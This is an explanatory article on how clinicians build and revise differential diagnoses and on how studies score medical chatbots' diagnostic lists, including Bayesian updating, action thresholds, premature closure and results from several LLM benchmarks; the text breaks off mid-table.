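# Communicating a differential diagnosis instead of one confident answer: how medical chatbots present several possible conditions

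## What a differential diagnosis is and how clinicians use it

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms. Clinicians order the list by how probable each condition is and how dangerous it would be to miss, and they revise it as evidence arrives. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) notes that thousands of diseases share a limited number of symptoms, so a complaint like fatigue initially has many possible causes. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* (2026), Marc Succi, a physician at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, gives the example of heart failure and asthma, which can cause very similar symptoms, so the doctor orders tests to tell them apart.

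People now bring the same complaints to chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text in response to text. A chatbot can reply with several possible conditions or only one. Whether one reply is better depends on what the list is for, which clinicians have had a long time to work out.

### From first hypotheses to a diagnosis

Psychologists in the 1970s watched doctors and students interview people playing patients, and asked the interviewers to think aloud. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then looked for information to confirm or refute them (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*). Doctors who work this way spend the rest of the interview looking for the other findings that should be present if each hypothesis is true (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002, *Clinical problem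 solving and diagnostic decision making*).

The early hypotheses determine which questions are worth asking. If a patient has a bad headache and the doctor is considering migraine and brain haemorrhage, asking how quickly the pain reached its worst is much more useful than asking how much it hurts, because both conditions can hurt a great deal. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) proposes measuring a question's value by how much uncertainty its answer removes. It treats a hypothesis as robust if it still holds after several informative questions, and as weakly supported from the start if a single discriminating finding is enough to overturn it.

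Good diagnosticians differ from poor ones mainly in their knowledge of particular diseases, not in their method. Schmidt and Mamede report that medical students also form and test hypotheses, but their hypotheses are worse. Success on one case does not predict success on the next, even within a specialty. In familiar cases, experts often skip explicit testing and recognise the pattern, much as people recognise a face. They turn to the slower process of testing hypotheses when no pattern fits or when several do, and in the latter case they have a differential diagnosis to work through.

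The list usually narrows as answers and test results come in, and at some point the clinician has to act. A working diagnosis is the explanation a clinician acts on for now, while alternatives remain possible. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Has sufficient information been collected?* describes it as the most likely diagnosis on the list, not yet confirmed and with other diseases still possible. The National Academies also use the term for a whole list. The narrower sense is more useful because a doctor who is still considering several conditions has to choose what to do next.

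The final diagnosis is the explanation that clinicians judge good enough to give the patient as the diagnosis. Before giving it, they are supposed to check whether it accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one disease is enough to explain everything. Some uncertainty remains even after these checks. The National Academies quote the physician Jerome Kassirer: "Absolute certainty in diagnosis is unattainable". In Kassirer's view, clinicians should reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment well. Treatment may start before the final diagnosis, as when a doctor gives preventive antibiotics after a tick bite, and the patient's response then becomes evidence. It is weak evidence, because people may recover for other reasons and the right drug does not work for everyone.

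### Revising the list with numbers

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for how far a new finding should move the probabilities. It needs two things for each condition: the probability before the finding, and the likelihood of the finding, meaning how often it occurs in patients who have that condition. Multiply the two, then divide by the total over all the conditions, so that the results add up to 100%:

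new probability = (old probability × likelihood) / (sum of old probability × likelihood over every condition)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a patient has a severe headache. Before further questions, the probabilities are 70% for migraine, 25% for another benign cause and 5% for a brain haemorrhage. The patient then says the pain peaked within a minute.

| Condition | Before | Likelihood of the finding | Product | After |
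|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 70% | 0.05 | 0.035 | 35% |
| Another benign cause | 25% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Brain haemorrhage | 5% | 0.80 | 0.040 | 40% |

The products add up to 0.100, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One sentence from the patient has moved haemorrhage from the bottom of the list to the top, but the patient is still more likely than not to have something else.

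Migraine began 14 times as probable as haemorrhage (70 against 5), but the finding is 16 times as likely with haemorrhage as with migraine (0.80 against 0.05). Doctors call this second figure the likelihood ratio. Because it is slightly larger than 14, haemorrhage ends up slightly more probable than migraine.

If the patient had instead said that the pain took longer than a minute to peak, the likelihoods would be 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and the same arithmetic would put migraine at 74%, the other benign cause at 25% and haemorrhage at about 1%. The question was useful because its two possible answers lead to such different probabilities. Asking about nausea would not have changed the probabilities if nausea were equally common under all three conditions.

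The calculation only redistributes probability among the conditions already on the list, whoever wrote it. A condition that nobody thought of has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. Meningitis, for instance, is not in the table, so no amount of fever or neck stiffness could bring it to the top. Elstein and Schwarz warn that in complex cases the initial set of hypotheses often lacks the right answer. The clinician then has to rebuild the list, because reweighting the old one will not help.

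Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of doctors used Bayesian methods in daily practice. The more recent *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) similarly describes clinicians as forming, testing and revising hypotheses by rule of thumb and seldom calculating. Bayes' theorem is best used as a standard for how much a clinician should revise an opinion, which lets researchers notice when the revision is too small.

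### Why an unlikely danger stays on the list

Before the patient described the onset, the probability of haemorrhage was 5%. A doctor who kept only the likeliest explanations would have dropped it and had no particular reason to ask about onset. This is why *Clinical Reasoning*, a University of Washington textbook for medical students, defines the differential as both the most likely and the most serious diagnoses that might explain the symptoms. A must-not-miss condition is one that clinicians keep on the list even when it is unlikely, because missing it does great harm.

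Medical teachers have devised ways to make sure doctors consider such conditions. In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed checklists for particular complaints, which would force doctors to consider the must-not-miss diagnoses even when a case feels familiar. *Taking Advantage of the Teachable Moment* (2017) describes a simpler method called SPIT, in which the trainee has to name a serious, a probable, an interesting and a treatable diagnosis. *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments* (2021) reports that experienced general practitioners in these settings described excluding serious disease as their priority and said that a diagnosis might have to wait.

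None of this settles how unlikely a condition must become before a doctor can let it go. Decision theory has an answer, the action threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013) traces the idea to a paper that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which is short. Let *benefit* be what a patient who has the disease gains if the doctor acts, compared with doing nothing. Let *harm* be what a patient who does not have the disease loses if the doctor acts. If the probability of disease is p, acting brings an expected gain of p × benefit and an expected loss of (1 − p) × harm. The gain is the larger of the two whenever

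p > harm / (harm + benefit)

The idea was first applied to deciding when to treat, but the malaria paper extends it to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. Sending someone with a headache for an urgent brain scan is a similar decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a needless scan does a healthy patient 1 unit of harm and a timely scan gives a patient with a haemorrhage 19 units of benefit. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

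Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of haemorrhage, and all of them are scanned. Fifty have a haemorrhage and gain 19 units each, or 950 in total. The other 950 lose one unit each, so the gains and losses cancel, which makes 5% the threshold for scanning. If each patient's chance were 1%, scanning them all would gain 190 units and lose 990. At 40%, the gains would far exceed the losses.

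The question about onset therefore reordered the list and also determined which side of the threshold the patient was on, with one answer putting the patient at eight times the threshold and the other well below it. Elsewhere, the National Academies apply the same logic to tests, reasoning that a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the threshold. In their example, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would treat the patient in either case, so the test would not be useful to them.

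For some diseases, the probability of disease that justifies treatment is very low. The National Academies' 2015 report gives the examples of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The benefit of treating these conditions promptly can greatly outweigh the harm of treating some people unnecessarily. The threshold is higher when the treatment itself is dangerous.

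Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, refined the scheme for cases in which an available test carries risks. They derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two. The National Academies' 2015 report includes a case from 1983 that illustrates the upper threshold. A 90-year-old lawyer, still practising, had a new nodule in one lung. Cancer was so likely, and a biopsy so risky at that age, that the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating the patient for cancer without one.

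Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that practising doctors have made little use of the threshold model, largely because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors seem to apply. People do not weigh risks in the way the theory assumes. The original version also did not explicitly include the patient's own values, which can change the threshold considerably. If the patient with the headache minds a needless scan twice as much as the doctor supposed, harm becomes 2 and the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. Setting the threshold therefore requires a judgement about what matters to the patient as well as medical knowledge.

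The model separates the probability of a disease from the decision to act on it, which doctors tend to conflate. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one. Their caution is reasonable, and a threshold lets them act on it without inflating the probability. A doctor can believe that haemorrhage is improbable, tell the patient so, and still order the scan.

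### How clinicians settle too early

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis and adjusting too little afterwards. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, illustrate anchoring with a patient whose aortic dissection looks at first like a heart attack. The clinician starts by suspecting a heart attack and then cannot properly use the findings that conflict with it. In the invented headache case, a doctor anchors by lowering the probability of migraine only from 70% to 60% after hearing about the sudden onset, when the evidence calls for 35%. It would be premature closure if the doctor stopped at "migraine" and never asked about onset.

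Anchoring and premature closure often occur together. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017), a small simulation study, found that both were among the most frequent errors and that clinicians who anchored were more likely to close early. Confirmation bias is closely related to anchoring, but Martínez and Martínez (2026) distinguish the two in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. Anchoring concerns the weight given to the first cue, while confirmation bias arises afterwards, when the clinician looks for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and discounts the rest. They add that an anchor can also help, because doctors who start from the true frequency of a disease tend to make better estimates.

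Most later writers on how often doctors settle on a diagnosis too early (premature closure) cite *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005). The study collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 of the 100 errors. Premature closure was the most common cause, and lack of knowledge was an uncommon one. Most cases had several causes, almost six on average, so premature closure was seldom the only one.

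Later findings are mostly similar. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023), premature closure was among the three most common types of error. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (2022), doctors recalling their own mistakes most often blamed anchoring, premature closure and availability bias (the tendency to favor whatever comes easily to mind). But *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room* (2022), also from Japan, found fewer premature closures than earlier studies had, and overconfidence was among the leading problems.

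Some of the disagreement is probably about words. The Japanese survey defined anchoring for its participants as clinging to one's first thought and not considering other possibilities, which could equally define premature closure. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, raise the more basic objection that researchers have usually inferred premature closure from a wrong answer instead of measuring it. They also argue that it results from a doctor's confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis and is not a bias in its own right. In their experiment, students who met a misleading cue early went through the case faster, which fits this view.

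*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) covers 347 people admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two clinicians reviewed the patients' records and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15%. The most common contributing factor was the treating doctors' failure to consider the correct diagnosis, which occurred in 40 of the 52 cases. This is not quite the same as premature closure, since a doctor may search at length and still not think of the right disease.

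Almost all of this evidence starts from cases that went wrong, so it shows what errors have in common but not how often doctors settle on a diagnosis early and are right. Elstein and Schwarz wrote in 2002 that nobody had established how common these mistakes were, and that expert reasoning is very likely to be right in most cases.

If misplaced confidence is the underlying problem, it matters whether doctors know how sure they should be. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so well-calibrated claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Experience alone does not guarantee good calibration. Awanzo and Thompson describe a simulation in which nurses and nursing students had to identify patients at risk of a critical event. Students were underconfident, experienced critical-care nurses were overconfident, and the nurses were no better calibrated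 than the students. The National Academies see feedback as the remedy, but note that doctors who never learn how a case turned out tend to count it as a success.

### When one answer is enough

Not every patient needs a differential diagnosis. The National Academies give the example of Lyme disease, which a clinician can diagnose on sight from its bull's-eye rash. Slower analysis adds nothing when a finding is distinctive enough. In the terms of the headache example, such a finding is common in one condition and extremely rare in all the others, so observing it once brings the probability close to 100%. Perfect signs are scarce, though. Doctors have long treated Koplik's spots, which appear inside the mouth, as proof of measles, but they have also reported them with other viruses.

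Clinicians often settle on a single diagnosis in ordinary practice. In a study of children with acute infections in primary care, *Point-of-care C-reactive protein test results in acute infections in children* (2022), doctors recorded only one diagnosis in 82% of episodes and were unsure of their preliminary diagnosis in about 9%. They may have considered other conditions without recording them. Still, most of these children had colds, ear infections or similar illnesses, so a list of rare conditions would have helped few of them.

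Listing serious conditions can also harm patients, because each one gives doctors a reason to order a test. Cardiac catheterisation and invasive biopsies can injure or occasionally kill. A false positive or a slightly abnormal result leads to further tests and sometimes to treatment for a disease the patient does not have. The National Academies attribute part of the overuse of testing to doctors' fear of missing something, and quote the surgeon Atul Gawande: "I am far more concerned about doing too little than doing too much". They also report growing recognition that very aggressive testing exposes patients to harm without making diagnoses any more certain. Even before any test, a patient who came in with a headache and heard the words "brain haemorrhage" may spend the night worrying, even if the doctor also said the chance was 1%.

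A sensible list therefore leaves out some possible conditions, and the threshold is a rough guide to which ones. Dropping a harmless condition with a 5% probability does almost no harm if it calls for the same painkiller as migraine, but a haemorrhage that is just as likely has to stay on the list until someone has asked how fast the pain came on.

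## How good the lists are that models produce

Researchers score chatbots' differential diagnoses in several ways, and the choice of method can make models look better than doctors in one study and nearly useless in another.

### Three ways to score a list

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k conditions listed, so top-1 accuracy counts only the first condition. It doesn't measure whether the other conditions on the list are plausible.

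A model's list can be compared with one that an expert has written for the same case. Coverage is the share of the expert's conditions that the model also named, and precision is the share of the model's conditions that the expert also named. Longer lists tend to have higher coverage but lower precision.

All-or-nothing scoring also needs an expert's answer key. A list gets credit only if it includes every diagnosis in the key and no others.

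Suppose the patient with the sudden headache turns out to have a brain haemorrhage. An expert's list for the case has five conditions: brain haemorrhage, migraine, meningitis, a clot in the veins of the brain and a tear in a neck artery. Three invented chatbots produce these lists:

| Chatbot's list | Top-1 | Top-3 | Coverage | Precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage | Right | Right | 20% | 100% | Fail |
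| Migraine, brain haemorrhage, meningitis, sinusitis | Wrong | Right | 60% | 75% | Fail |
| Brain haemorrhage, the expert's other four, sinusitis | Right | Right | 100% | 83% | Fail |

The first chatbot gave only one answer, but it gets full marks for top-k accuracy because that answer happens to be right. It gets no credit under all-or-nothing scoring, and neither does the third chatbot, which named everything the expert did but added sinusitis. None of these scores accounts for danger, so leaving out meningitis lowers a list's coverage as much as leaving out migraine.

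Some researchers give partial credit. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of clinical decision-making, uses a grading prompt with marks of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 for how well the differential and its supporting evidence match a reference answer. The second list above would probably get 50 or 75. These marks distinguish a near miss from a hopeless list, but the grader has to decide what counts as "mostly reasonable".

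The best model can also depend on which score is used. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families on 302 difficult published cases, each with a human-written differential. They varied the settings to get 24 combinations of model and settings, and each attempt could list up to seven diagnoses. They ranked the combinations by the precision of a single list and by the coverage of five pooled lists. None of the five best combinations on precision was among the five best on coverage.

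Le Bronnec and Yokota tested whether a model covers more diagnoses when it is shown its earlier lists and asked not to repeat them. Compared with asking afresh each time, this raised coverage in only one of eight combinations and lowered it by 7.9% on average. Their measure depends on the human's list being complete, since a plausible diagnosis that the human left out gets no credit.

### Rao and colleagues' finding that differentials are the weakest stage

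The most prominent evidence that models are bad at differentials comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). Marc Succi, the physician who gave the example of heart failure and asthma, co-wrote it.

The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The oldest included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model worked through 29 vignettes, or written cases, from the teaching pages of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The vignettes unfold in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A fifth category covers miscellaneous questions. At each stage, the model can see the earlier text and its own earlier answers.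 Every model completed the full set three times, giving 258 responses per model on each run and 16,254 in total.

The manual's questions ask the reader to select all the options that apply. The models replied in free text, and medical students, one per reply, matched the replies to the options in the answer key. Full credit required every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate, the share of questions on which a model did not get full credit, often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis. It was lowest for final diagnosis, and the other three categories fell in between.

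Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy in the five categories on a radar chart with five spokes, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area that a perfect model would fill. If r1 to r5 are the accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (r1·r2 + r2·r3 + r3·r4 + r4·r5 + r5·r1) / 5

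Each accuracy appears in two of the five products, so one weak stage lowers both. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64, whereas ordinary accuracy for all 21 models lay between 0.81 and 0.90. The researchers take the wider spread as a sign that the new score captures differences that ordinary accuracy misses. Some of the extra spread comes from the arithmetic, because a model with equal accuracy at every stage scores the square of that accuracy, which turns 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.81 into 0.66. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

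Models optimised for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the rest. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search to compare base models under equal conditions, so the results do not show the best these models could do.

The researchers write that clinicians preserve uncertainty and keep refining the differential, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". This interpretation goes further than the scores. If it is right, premature closure is a consistent tendency of these models that has persisted across several generations.

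### Do the models really collapse onto one answer?

Failure rates above 80% sound as if the models had little idea what belonged on the list. But all-or-nothing credit produces high failure rates even for a fairly good judge. Suppose a question has eight options, and a model decides on each one independently, correctly accepting or rejecting it 80% of the time. It gets full credit only if all eight decisions are right:

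0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

This model makes more than six of the eight decisions correctly on average and still fails 83% of the questions. If it judged each option with 90% accuracy, it would fail 57% of them, and it would need about 92% to pass half. Real errors are not independent, and the questions differ in length, so the calculation only illustrates how harsh the scoring is.

The paper's own regression is consistent with this. Accuracy on differential questions was 8 percentage points below the reference group, which by elimination must be the questions about tests, while accuracy on final-diagnosis questions was 13 points above it. Accuracy was therefore 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses, a substantial gap but much smaller than one would guess from the failure rates.

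The regression and the failure rates are compatible only if "accuracy" here includes partial credit. The PrIME-LLM formula also suggests this. A model with an accuracy of 0.2 on differentials and perfect scores everywhere else would get (3 + 0.4) / 5, or 0.68, but the reasoning models averaged 0.76. To reach that average, they must have had an average accuracy of at least 0.4 on differentials, even with perfect scores everywhere else.

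Models probably judged most of the options in each list correctly, despite failure rates "often exceeding 0.80". Assuming an overall accuracy of 85% and equal numbers of questions in each category, the regression implies an accuracy of about 73% on differentials. If that is roughly the chance of judging one option correctly, a model would misjudge at least one option, and so fail the question, on 79% of questions with five options and 92% of questions with eight.

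The failure rate also does not separate lists that are too short from lists that are too long. A model that named only migraine would fail, and so would one that accepted all eight options. Showing that models narrow their lists to a single answer would require counting the correct options they left out and the incorrect ones they added. The claim would have much stronger support if omissions greatly outnumbered additions.

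No clinicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to compare models with humans. They contrast models that collapse onto one answer with clinicians who keep an open mind, but they have no data on the clinicians, and research on premature closure suggests that clinicians do not always keep an open mind. Doctors marked by the same rule might also have failed most of the differential questions.

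The finding that differentials were the models' weakest stage still holds, because it is true of accuracy as well as failure rate. But comparing them with final diagnoses is a little unfair, because the vignette has supplied more findings by then, and presumably fewer options are correct.

### AMIE on 302 hard published cases

A year earlier, Google researchers had reported that a language model wrote better differentials than doctors. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a model that Google had optimised for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Le Bronnec and Yokota later used the same cases.

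Two clinicians from a group of twenty read each case, and each first wrote a differential of at least three conditions without help. Both then revised their lists. One, chosen at random, used search engines and standard medical references, and the other used AMIE as well as those tools.

| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
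| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE's longer lists explain little of its lead over unaided clinicians. It gave ten conditions, while the median unaided clinician gave six. But when McDuff and colleagues cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the clinician's list for the same case, its accuracy barely changed, at 59.4%. Some of the cases may have been in AMIE's training data, but it also led in the 56 cases that the paper labels as having no overlap, presumably with that data. In those cases, its top-10 accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 34.6% for unaided clinicians.

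Clinicians who used AMIE put the right diagnosis first about as often as those who used search, but they were more likely to include it somewhere in their list of ten. Clinicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases after using AMIE, compared with 37 after using search. They dropped it in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search.

Clinicians with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. They typically asked it two or three questions per case, so sometimes they may not have asked the one that would have brought up the right diagnosis. At other times they may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

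The researchers also had specialists rate each list as a whole, which matters because top-10 accuracy gives full credit to ten guesses if one happens to be right. The specialists judged that 55% of AMIE's lists contained every reasonable candidate. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, AMIE averaged 4.34 and unaided clinicians 3.74. These results suggest that language models can consider several diagnoses at once. However, AMIE was a specialised system whose task was to produce a list, and a general chatbot talking to a worried user may behave differently.

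McDuff and colleagues are cautious about their result. Doctors' performance on these puzzles is a poor guide to their wider competence, and most patients do not have the kind of disease featured in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE also received a finished case report, so it did not have to work out what to ask. On the other hand, the clinicians could see the images and tables in the reports, while AMIE had only the text.

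### The Boston clinic study

In October 2026, news outlets reported that a Google chatbot had suggested diagnoses to 98 patients at a clinic in Boston. The reports were based on a paper in *The Lancet*, which Google announced in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). The researchers had posted a detailed version in March as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026).

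The chatbot was a newer version of AMIE that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning. The study took place between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Adults with an urgent appointment and a single complaint typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. At the end of the chat, AMIE listed possible diagnoses in tentative terms and suggested that patients discuss them with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The clinic's triage staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

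Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. This diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 and among the first seven in 88 (90%). A condition "very close, but not exact" also counted as a match.

These figures are much better than AMIE's 29% and 59% on the published puzzles, even though AMIE now had only a typed conversation to work from. The patients' complaints were more ordinary, and the underlying model was newer. The standard of correctness was also less strict. Tests confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 cases. In the other 52, it relied on a clinician's judgement, often because the problem went away before anyone needed to investigate.

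That judgement was not independent of the chatbot, because the clinic sent each doctor a transcript of the chat, including AMIE's list, before the appointment. In 44 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they said they had read the transcript or a summary, and in 57% of those 44 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If a doctor had no test result and adopted one of AMIE's suggestions, that suggestion would later count as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, which could be because of this influence or because those cases were easier.

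Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's lists with those in the doctors' notes. Three physicians rated both lists for each patient without knowing which was which, and the lists did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.6). With 98 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The doctors had also examined the patient and in many cases read AMIE's list, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working alone.

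In this clinic, AMIE tended to list more possible conditions than the doctors did, so the researchers cut the two lists for each patient to equal length to keep the raters from guessing the source. This was sensible, but it removed a difference that bears on whether models settle on a diagnosis too early. In interviews, the supervising physicians raised the concern that AMIE might give broad lists in complex cases. AMIE's designers instructed it to maintain a differential and revise it during the conversation, so the breadth may be due as much to those instructions as to the model.

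A longer list can do harm, too. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. No chat met the criteria for stopping it. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. The published conclusion is that the evidence does not yet support letting the chatbot diagnose on its own.

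### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models do well when researchers ask for one diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 333 clinician-written cases. Another language model played the patient, and the model under test had to question it, order examinations and record a diagnosis within 32 turns. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most accurate, each with the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases.

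The researchers then applied an all-or-nothing rule. To pass a case, a model had to get the diagnosis right, raise every topic the clinicians considered essential, use all the required tools and follow any restrictions on their use. The median case had four essential topics and five required tools. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 29.4%, although it raised 90% of the essential topics on average. It used all the required tools in only 44% of cases, which accounts for most of its failures. The rule caught real omissions, but the pass rate greatly understates how often the model found the disease.

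*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians, four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a medical chatbot, in 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Doctorina did best, with the right first diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, but most of the researchers work for the company behind it.

Their second score is more informative about differentials. An answer counts if it matches either the reference diagnosis or an alternative on the reference list.

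| Respondent | Matches the reference diagnosis | Matches it or a listed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

The physicians had the lowest score in the first column but scored higher than GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the second. When the physicians missed the reference diagnosis, about two-thirds of their answers were still on the list of plausible alternatives, compared with under 40% for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini. A wrong but plausible answer is often less serious, since it may call for the same next test as the right diagnosis. Small differences between the physicians and the general-purpose models mean little, because the consultations were synthetic and the two groups were reviewed in separate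 rounds.

Both studies show that the newest models are good at picking one condition. Neither scores a complete list from these models, so the studies don't show whether the models have become equally good at naming the other possible conditions.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Cases | What the model had to go on | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 29 teaching vignettes | Text in stages | All-or-nothing | Differential failures often above 80% |
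| McDuff and colleagues | 302 published puzzles | Text of the full case report | Top-10 | 59.1% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 clinic patients | Its own typed interview | Top-7 | 90% |
| Fang and colleagues | 333 simulated patients | Its own interview and tests | One final diagnosis | Up to 90.7% |

Differences in scoring probably explain most of the disagreement. In Boston, the same 98 lists were 56% accurate when only the first condition counted and 90% accurate when the first seven did. In *KlinikeBench*, the same conversations by Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7% for the diagnosis and 29.4% under the all-or-nothing rule. Rao and colleagues' failure rates cannot be compared directly with AMIE's top-10 accuracy, because a list of ten that contained the right diagnosis and one condition too many would count as a failure for Rao and a success for AMIE.

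The amount of information also affects accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Fang and colleagues compared giving some models the patient's full history at once with letting them conduct the interview. When the models had to gather the information themselves, DeepSeek-v4-pro was 34.5 points less accurate and DeepSeek-v4-flash was 46.2 points less accurate, but GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate. GPT-5.4 may have gained because the interview also let models order tests, while the history provided in the other condition apparently included no test results.

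The difficulty of the cases can outweigh all of this. AMIE did much worse on the published puzzles than on the Boston patients, even though it had far more information about the puzzles. The vignettes don't isolate the effect of sparse information either, because the questions about the differential come early, when the model knows less, and also have a different answer key from the later questions.

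The effect of model age is easiest to see in *KlinikeBench*, which tested old and new models on the same cases under the same rules. GPT-4o got 66.4% of the diagnoses right, GPT-5.4 got 80.2% and GPT-6-astra got 87.4%. The 21-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra is large, but it is only about a third of the 61-point gap between Claude Opus 5's results under the two scoring rules. Rao and colleagues also found that newer models generally did better within each developer's range, but differentials remained the weakest stage. A model can also get better at the final diagnosis without assessing cases much more thoroughly. In *KlinikeBench*, GPT-6-astra was 7 points better than GPT-5.4 at finding the disease, but under the all-or-nothing rule it passed 24.3% of cases, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5.4.

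## Committing to an answer before the evidence is in

People rarely tell a chatbot everything in their first message. Someone might report a bad headache that started this morning, mention a stiff neck two messages later, and remember a new medicine only when the chatbot asks. The model could name a diagnosis after any of these messages, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to do so too early. If a case takes six messages to tell, and the model has a 20% chance of answering at each of the first five, the chance that it waits for the sixth is 0.8^5, or about 33%. It would answer too early in the other 67% of conversations.

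### Cases told piece by piece

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) introduces MINT, a benchmark that tests both what models answer and when they answer. The researchers took 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing collections and used a language model to split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, the examination findings and the laboratory results. Presenting a case took about nine turns on average. When the researchers rejoined the pieces in a single message, average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of accuracy on the original text, so the splitting had lost very little information.

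They then gave the pieces to 11 models in two ways. In the question-first version, the model saw the question and the answer options before any facts about the patient. After each new piece, it could wait, answer or change an earlier answer, and its instructions were to wait if it did not have enough information. In the question-last version, it received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end. These are the results for five of the models on the 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams:

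| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
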